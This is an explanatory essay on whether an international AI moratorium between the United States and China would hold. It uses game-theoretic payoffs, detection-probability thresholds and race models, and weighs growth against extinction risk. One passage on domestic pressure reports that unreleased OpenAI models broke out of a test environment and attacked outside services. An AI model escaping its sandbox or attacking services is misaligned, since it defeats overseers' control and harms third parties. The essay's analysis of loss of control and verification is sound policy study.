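# Whether an international AI moratorium would hold, given the costs of keeping it and of breaking it

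## The bargain and the condition for it to hold

An AI moratorium is an agreed halt, for a fixed or open-ended period, to developing artificial intelligence beyond a stated level. Most current proposals target superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Their supporters fear that developers would lose control of such a system, or that whoever held it could dominate everyone else, and they want time to deal with those dangers before anyone builds one. People could keep using existing AI during the moratorium.

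The parties would have to be states, above all the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Courts can enforce a contract between two companies, with the help of the police if necessary, but states have nothing comparable. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction, and it has no force to carry out its judgments. A state that wins a case can appeal to the United Nations Security Council, but the United States and China both hold a veto there. In 1986 the Court ruled against the United States over its support for armed rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. A government can also often withdraw from a treaty just by giving notice.

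A moratorium therefore lasts only while each state does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Whether each does depends partly on the terms, which differ a good deal between proposals.

### What is on the table

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Early supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000 signatures. The statement is one sentence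 long and does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how anyone would verify compliance.

A month later came a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would sort training runs by the total computation they use, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single arithmetic steps):

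- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition would prohibit training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and would train under monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, they could train freely.

These limits are so strict that nobody could lawfully repeat the training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make cheating harder to detect. It would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. To enforce the agreement, it would use export controls and sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt forbidden projects. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan gives up the American lead in AI and that the political will for it does not exist.

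The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", released a plan in July 2026 for a pause with a definite end (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Its *AI 2040* announcement recommends, rather than predicts, this "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In the timetable given by the economist Gan in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries strike a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters. The draft treaty would stop development much earlier and at a much lower level of capability, so it would forgo more of AI's benefits but keep the parties further from the systems they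 fear.

Pressure for restraint was also growing inside the companies. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that by the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly supported him, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

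They endorsed something short of a moratorium. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that "pacing" does not mean halting training or technical progress, and Altman made the same qualification. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei also ranked the agreements rival governments might reach. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible, followed by shared testing before release, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and finally a general pause. Amodei added that democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed further. David Sacks, a former Trump official, cited a similar worry as a reason not to slow down at all.

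Governments have agreed on much less. Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents but no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not imply a shared concern with superintelligence in the sense used here. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described private talks going on while Trump rejected guardrails in public.

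The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but Bessent's account contains nothing so broad. The leaders were far apart on regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology kept under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

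Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An incident channel and a rule about military decisions may build some trust, but neither limits what a country can develop.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

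Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players here are two states, and each can comply with the moratorium or breach it by advancing its AI. Each outcome gives each state a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for that state. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither state can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for either state.

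Two states each have two choices, so there are four outcomes. The table shows one state's payoffs, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival complies | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **State advances** | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

C is a state's payoff when both states comply, and R is its payoff when both race. A breakout is an advance by one state, usually in secret, while the other still complies, and T is the payoff from a breakout that goes unanswered. S is the payoff to a state that waits while its rival advances. The numbers come from Gan's model of an AI agreement, and the later worked examples reuse them. They are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much governments value survival or supremacy. Only the order of the payoffs and the relative size of the gaps between them matter.

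With T > C > R > S, the states are in a **prisoner's dilemma**. If the rival complies, advancing yields 3.2 and complying yields 2.5. If the rival advances, advancing yields 1.0 and complying yields 0.6. Each state therefore advances whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 by complying. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin suggests that the leading American laboratories see their position in much this way, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

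Suppose instead that a breakout is dangerous even for the state that makes it, so that T falls to 2.0, below C. The game is then a **stag hunt**, or trust game, named after the story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. A state now does best to comply if its rival complies, but still does best to advance if its rival advances. This gives two equilibria, and which one the states reach depends on trust. With these numbers, a state should comply if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to comply.

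In **chicken**, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, the mutual race is the worst outcome. If R falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and the other payoffs in the table stay the same, a state facing an advancing rival does better to wait and get 0.6 than to race and get 0.2. In each of the two stable outcomes, one state advances and the other gives way. Each would rather be the one that advances, so each has a reason to commit to advancing early and visibly.

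Much of the dispute over a moratorium is about the order of these four letters. Scher and colleagues start from the view that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably escape control, whoever built it. A government that shared this view would put T far below C, and its main problem would be to convince its rival that it meant to comply. A government that expects to control what it builds, and to gain lasting power from it, faces the prisoner's dilemma. The order depends on what each government believes, and two governments may believe different things. The prisoner's dilemma is the harder test for a moratorium, because even a state that is certain of its rival's compliance gains by cheating, unless something makes cheating less attractive.

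### The central condition

Suppose the rival complies, and let *p* be the detection probability, the chance that the rival finds a breakout in time for a response to matter. If it does, it restarts its own programme, and the violator gets the mutual race, R. This is a restorative response, one that only returns the parties to where they would be without the agreement. If the rival finds nothing, or finds it too late, the violator gets T. The expected payoff from breaking the moratorium is the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

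p × R + (1 − p) × T

Keeping the moratorium pays C. So complying pays when

C ≥ p × R + (1 − p) × T

which rearranges to

**p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)**

The numerator is the temptation, which is how much better a successful breakout is for a state than compliance, and the denominator is how much better a successful breakout is than a failed one.

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold detection probability is (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. If the detection probability is only 20%, a breakout is worth 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.76 on average, more than the 2.5 from complying, so the state cheats. At 50%, a breakout is worth 2.1 and the state complies. A fairly unreliable inspection system would therefore be enough to deter a breakout, because it makes cheating worth less on average than complying, even if it could not reliably stop an attempt. Gan notes that at the threshold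 an attempt would still succeed about 68% of the time.

If T rises to 5 and nothing else changes, the threshold becomes (5 − 2.5) / (5 − 1.0) = 2.5 / 4, or 62.5%. The inspection system that was good enough before now falls well short. At T = 10 the threshold is 83%, and at T = 50 it is 97%. As the prize grows, the highest chance of escape at which a moratorium would still hold falls towards zero.

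The cost of keeping the moratorium lowers C. If forgone benefits and the burden of inspection reduced C by 0.5, the threshold in the first example would rise from 32% to 55% with no change in the prize. If C fell to R, the moratorium would hold only if detection were certain, and if C fell below R, the state would have no reason to join. The condition also has to hold for both states. The leader and the follower in AI may have quite different payoffs, so detection must be good enough to meet the higher of their two thresholds.

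The argument depends on S, even though S does not appear in the formula. The condition assumes that a state which discovers a breakout will restart its programme, but the state will want to do so only if racing beats waiting (R > S). In a game of chicken, S is greater than R, so the victim of a breakout would rather give way, and a violator that knows this has little to fear from discovery.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee compliance either, because the calculation assumes that the rival complies. If the detection probability is 50%, breaking out against a complying rival is worth 2.1, less than the 2.5 from mutual compliance. But complying while the rival secretly advances is worth 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, less than the 1.0 from a mutual race. Good enough detection thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual compliance is an equilibrium but so is the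 mutual race, as Gan also finds. In this example, a state should comply if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

People who think a moratorium could hold have reasons to think the threshold is low and the chance of detection is high. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which Scher and colleagues count on inspectors being able to find. A state that breaks out also risks losing control of its AI, which makes a breakout less valuable even to that state. People who expect a collapse reply that a lead in AI could compound until no rival could counter it, which would make T enormous and leave little time to act on a detected violation. They can accept the formula and still expect the moratorium to fail. The two camps disagree about whether AI pushes the threshold above what detection and punishment can achieve.

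## What a state gives up by keeping the moratorium

A state that keeps the moratorium gives up whatever further AI progress would have brought it, from faster growth to a military edge. It also avoids some danger and stops spending on the race. C, the payoff from mutual compliance, combines these losses and gains. If what the state gives up lowers C from 2.5 to 1.5 while T and R stay the same, the threshold detection probability rises from 32% to (3.2 − 1.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 1.7 / 2.2, or 77%. A 50% chance of catching a breakout could then sustain the agreement if C were 2.5, but not if it were 1.5.

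Giving up military advantage tempts a state to cheat more than giving up revenue does, because a state can pursue military advantage directly through a secret programme. It cannot openly sell services from a hidden data centre, so it would recover little lost revenue until it operated in the open. A state concerned mainly about revenue therefore has more reason to withdraw from the treaty than to cheat on it.

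### Investment and short-run growth

The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will make capital investments of about $957 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). AI infrastructure accounts for much of the increase. Governments have never halted an industry of this size by treaty. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws a comparison with CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion at the time. The nine companies' forecast investment for 2026 is nearly a hundred times that, before adjusting for inflation.

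The American economy has come to depend on AI investment. It grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in information-processing equipment rose by 37.4% (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026).

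A halt would probably subtract less than that. Much of the equipment is imported, and imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated. Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) finds that AI-related imports largely offset the contribution of AI-related investment. The boom also takes workers and chips from other uses. Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) reports that construction of business premises other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, so some of those resources could go back to other projects.

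The stock market may be more vulnerable to a halt. Baker attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to gains in share prices, which a halt could reverse. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) describes a scenario in which a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit lower global growth by 0.4% relative to the baseline. A treaty that ended frontier development might well cause a larger fall in AI shares.

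But companies would save the money they now spend keeping up with each other. The blog Continuations argues that the race destroys capital and that an enforced pause would give revenue time to catch up with what AI can already do. That seems plausible for companies that invest mainly because their rivals do, provided they can keep selling their existing models.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

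If AI's supporters are right, the disruption of stopping is small beside the loss of what more capable systems would have produced. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs that loss against the danger. In the basic model, each further year of using advanced AI raises consumption at a rate *g* but carries a probability *δ* of human extinction. Society should carry on as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life from one more year and the right side is the extra growth. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000 per person, so *v* is roughly 6. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, it would be worth using only if the annual risk of extinction were below 10% / 6, or about 1.7%.

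As people grow richer, *v* rises, and society should stop when *v* reaches *g* / *δ*, which is 10 with 10% growth and a 1% annual risk. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

With *γ* = 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. *v* then rises slowly, and consumption must grow 55-fold to raise it from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three cumulative risk of extinction. With *γ* = 2, well-being has a ceiling, and *v* reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4% cumulative risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop at once in either case. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how much the answer can vary.

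A richer version of the model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the start. With *γ* = 2 and 10% growth, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does, and they directly offset the lives at risk.

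In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. A 10% risk is twice what the society in Jones's model should accept for growth alone, but only about a third of what it should accept for growth and much longer lives. On these numbers, the case for a moratorium depends heavily on whether AI would lead to medical advances that greatly lengthen lives.

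### How long a delay is worth

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

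Few supporters of a moratorium want to give up superintelligence for ever, so the length of the delay matters more. Suppose that a launch today would kill everyone with probability *p₀*, and that safety research reduces this risk at a continuous rate *r*. Let *m₀* be the annual death rate now (1/40) and *m₁* the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The delay that maximises life expectancy is

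t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. The best moment comes when one more year of safety work would save fewer expected years of life than the year's ordinary deaths cost. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
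|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and it need not last long if safety improves fast. A five-year pause like the one in Plan A is within the range of delays these assumptions support, but a halt of several decades is hard to justify on them. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the best delay, while expecting a much better quality of life after superintelligence usually shortens it. Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest once researchers can study a finished system, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. The draft treaty would stop development long before such a system exists.

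Bostrom's model counts only people now alive, so it leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. Many supporters of a moratorium consider that the greatest loss. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and concedes that many people would disagree. Jones's basic model also leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause and, after correcting an error in the code, finds that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

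A further limitation, more important for stability, is that each model has a single decision-maker choosing for everyone. The models can therefore help show whether a mutual halt beats a mutual race (C against R), but not whether a state would rather break out while its rival waits (T against C). A government could accept every number in these papers, conclude that the world should pause, and still be tempted to cheat.

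### Leaders, followers and everyone else

The United States, as the leader, has the most money at stake. Five North American companies account for nearly 90% of investment by the nine cloud companies covered in Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026), and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu account for the rest. The United States also gives up the chance to turn its lead into lasting military superiority. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead that short is worth a great deal only if the next few months of progress could be decisive, as people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly believe. The essay *America First* questions whether China could overtake the United States at all, arguing that only the United States can produce a frontier model.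 If that is right, the United States faces much less danger from holding back.

A state that is behind in AI gives up its chance of overtaking the leader, but the leader also stops pulling away. The trailing state may still suspect that the moratorium is meant to keep it in second place. China's foreign ministry dismissed American companies' calls for slower development as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, link this reaction to fears of economic containment. They think Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

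Countries without frontier developers have little investment to lose and no lead to protect. Their citizens may still lose a lot, because growth is worth more to poor people. In Jones's model with *γ* = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a *v* of 2.5, compared with 6 for the average American. In exchange for 10% growth, that person should accept an annual extinction risk of up to 4%, and the average American up to 1.7%. Bostrom similarly finds that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch. Both results assume that the benefits would reach these people.

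As AI improves, all three groups probably give up more by keeping the moratorium. If the forecasts are right, a halt in 2027 would strand more capital than a halt in 2026, and the closer AI comes to curing major diseases, the more people lose by halting it. But more capable AI is also more dangerous, so a halt also avoids more risk. Growing wealth strengthens the case for a halt too, because in Jones's model richer people have more to lose and should take fewer chances. C therefore need not fall just because the technology has become more valuable.

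### Exemptions for narrow AI

A state gives up less if negotiators exempt uses of AI that pose little danger. The draft treaty would leave existing models in use and let developers build systems for particular tasks, such as driving cars, so most data centres would still be used. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests something similar for a milder policy of slowing automated AI research when it becomes dangerous. The institute would encourage companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to wider use of existing AI, safety work and applied systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

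Exemptions preserve much of AI's value if it comes from using today's models, but almost none if 10% growth and thousand-year lives require superintelligence. Medicine may fall in between. Bostrom accepts that if anti-aging treatments arrived without superintelligence, it could make sense to wait as long as 50 years to launch it, because most people would still live to see it. An exemption for medical AI could therefore reduce the largest loss in both models.

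Exemptions also leave more chips in service. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could let a violator move quickly, whereas a state that had to rebuild its chips and factories might need a decade or more. Suppose that exemptions raise C from 1.5 to 2.0, which lowers the detection rate needed for the agreement to hold from 77% to 55%. If inspectors would catch 70% of breakouts without exemptions, adding them would make the agreement hold, unless the extra chips in use reduced detection below 55%.

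### Pressure at home

Companies and shareholders can see what a halt costs them, but nobody can point to the catastrophe it prevented, so governments do not weigh these costs as an economist would. Bostrom warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one when it is needed, and that a recession during a pause could make countries more hostile to each other. In September, before any halt had cost anyone money, Leicht and Singer already thought Congress and Trump were unlikely to act.

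Public opinion could also make it harder for a government to leave a moratorium than to stay in it. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. IFP expects that if serious risks start to materialise, voters will demand action, possibly as crude as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres.

If companies and voters want to leave the moratorium, they are more likely to push their government to withdraw openly than to cheat. Better inspection cannot prevent open withdrawal. Once a state gives notice, its rival can restart too, and both end up with R. A moratorium will survive a change of government only if the new government values C above R.

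## How models represent the temptation to break it

The worked examples so far have assumed values for T and C, and so for the temptation to break a moratorium. Race models derive T and C from a state's beliefs about how much it would gain by reaching superintelligence first, and about how likely and how bad it would be to lose control of it. This means they can show which beliefs make racing a state's best choice.

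### Skimping on safety to get ahead

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

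Suppose two teams are complete enemies (*e* = 1) and each knows how capable the other is. Each considers losing as bad as a disaster, so the team that is behind takes no safety precautions. The leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead without being overtaken. If the lead is 0.1, the safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.2. Two equally capable teams that know they are equal take no safety precautions.

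Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply similar reasoning to states racing for a dangerous military technology. They find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. They also find that information about a rival can raise or lower the risk, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart but have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close. Inspectors who count a rival's chips also reveal how close it is, so inspections could reduce competition when one state is far ahead and intensify it when the two are close.

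The laggard's behaviour also depends on how hostile the two states are. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy is more dangerous.

In Armstrong's model, teams can slow down for safety but cannot agree to stop. The model also assigns a payoff of 0 to both a disaster and losing to a complete enemy, so teams cannot regard the disaster as worse. This is the first assumption many supporters of a moratorium would reject.

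### A choice between racing and pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, change both features. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. A pausing state develops more slowly but runs no such risk. Four quantities determine what each state should do:

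- **Capability gap (Δ):** the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and resources.
- **Winner's advantage (*W*):** how much worse it is to lose a safe race than to win it, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (winner takes all).
- **Cost of lost control (*L*):** how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Roussel and colleagues call it C, which here already stands for the payoff from mutual compliance.
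- **Technological uncertainty (*σ*):** how loosely capability predicts who will win.

A safe win pays 1, a safe loss pays 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs both states *L*. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. At parity this is 50%. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − *s*) / *σ* and *s* is a racer's chance of keeping control if it wins, here 0.85.

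Let *Q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If the rival is pausing, the state does better to pause too when

L ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

If the rival is racing, the state does better to pause when

L ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

Both thresholds rise with *W* and *Q*. A state is more tempted to race when the prize is bigger, and when it would probably lose on equal terms.

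For two equally matched states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.2, *Q* is 0.5 and *B* is 0.75. The first threshold, above which neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause, is (1 / 0.15) × 0.528 × 0.5 − 1, or about 0.76. The second, above which a state should pause even if its rival races, is (0.85 / 0.15) × 1.117 × 0.5 − 1, or about 2.16. The table gives the payoffs for three values of *L*.

| | L = 0.5 | L = 1.5 | L = 2.5 |
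|---|---|---|---|
| Racing while the rival pauses (T) | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Both pause (C) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race (R) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pausing while the rival races (S) | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

At *L* = 0.5 the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both states race, a world Roussel and colleagues call **Preemption**. At *L* = 1.5 it is a stag hunt, which they call **Trust**, and a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 30% likely to pause. At *L* = 2.5 each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call **Safe Harmony**.

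In these examples defeat is worth 0, so *L* measures how far below defeat a government ranks catastrophe. The threshold of 0.76 means that going from defeat to catastrophe must be at least about three-quarters as bad as going from victory to defeat. Anyone who thinks life under a rival's dominance would still be worth living would probably rank catastrophe that low, but some officials might not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a warning that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return. A government that believed the slogan would set *L* at zero and race.

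### Why a lead can make the laggard cheat

The fourth world, **Subversion**, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and *σ* is still 0.2, so the leader would win 73% of the time on equal terms. The leader should pause once *L* exceeds 0.70, even if its rival races. The laggard will not join the pause until *L* exceeds 1.57, because racing against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 27% to 44%. If both governments put *L* at 1, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

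Whether close rivals find it easier to agree is disputed. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to race peaks when states are neck and neck. An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view: the closer the competition, the more sense a truce makes, because cooperation can help both powers get transformative AI at about the same time and so preserve the balance between them. (That would be a truce about how to develop AI, not a halt.)

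The formulas give some support to both views. Equal rivals can keep a bargain more easily once they have one, because a mutual pause at exact parity is stable once *L* exceeds 0.76, and any gap raises that threshold for the laggard. But equal rivals can also stay stuck in a race that both fear, because a mutual race at parity remains stable until *L* reaches 2.16, a wider range than at any other gap.

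The other two quantities also affect the thresholds substantially. If *σ* is 0.1 instead of 0.2, capability predicts the winner more reliably and racing gives a bigger advantage, so the thresholds at parity rise from 0.76 and 2.16 to 1.59 and 8.86. With *σ* still at 0.1, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers them to 0.81 and 5.91.

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which amounts to setting *W* at 1. They also cite reasons to set it lower. Spies might steal whatever gave the winner its lead, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, in which case a defeated state would not have lost everything.

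### What the numbers leave out

A pause in this model differs from a moratorium because one state still reaches superintelligence first even when both pause. A state that pauses while its rival races still wins 32% of the time at parity. Under a real moratorium, the complying state would have stopped, so it would have almost no chance of beating a breakout it had not noticed. If a breakout were certain to win, and the value of a mutual pause stayed at 0.5, the threshold for a stable pause would be 2.33, about three times the model's threshold.

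Roussel and colleagues also link the speed a racing state gains to the risk it takes. They base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. A government that put the risk at only 5% but expected the same advantage from racing would keep a mutual pause only if *L* exceeded 4.28. Optimism about safety may therefore undermine a moratorium more than a strong desire to win does.

In the other direction, the model's threshold of 0.76 is for a pause with no inspections and no consequences for cheating. If the rival instead resumes racing whenever it detects a breakout in time, the central condition gives a threshold detection probability of only 15% at *L* = 0.5, and 51% even at *L* = 0. Inspection could thus preserve a pause that would fail in the model, although the required detection rate would be higher if a breakout were more likely to win.

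All of this depends on what governments believe *L* to be. Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures; the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year; and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. This is decent evidence of growing concern, but it does not show how any government ranks catastrophe against defeat. Concern can also fall. Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025.

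### RAND's model of acceleration

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, presents a simpler model. In it, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one country gets there first and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes a harm on both, written here as *k*.

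When the rival stays at the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the value of that gain exceeds the harm:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > k

Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and *x* is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone gains 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the harm is 1, both countries accelerate. If the harm is 2, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the stag hunt.

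RAND's model has no equivalent of Safe Harmony, because both countries suffer the harm if either accelerates, whichever reaches AGI first. A country that expects its rival to accelerate cannot avoid the harm by holding back, so it accelerates too, however large *k* is. In Roussel's model, by contrast, a pausing state sometimes wins and so prevents the catastrophe.

Real moratoriums are probably closer to RAND's model in this respect, because a state that has stopped development cannot save anyone by winning the race safely. Fear of catastrophe may then persuade a state to keep an agreement that its rival also keeps, but not to stop alone. However, RAND's baseline is continued development rather than a halt, and Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the benefits and risks.

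### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

RAND leaves open which of its two games the United States and China are in. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it is the second, which they call a trust dilemma. The main reason people give for racing is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman try to show that the same premise makes racing self-defeating.

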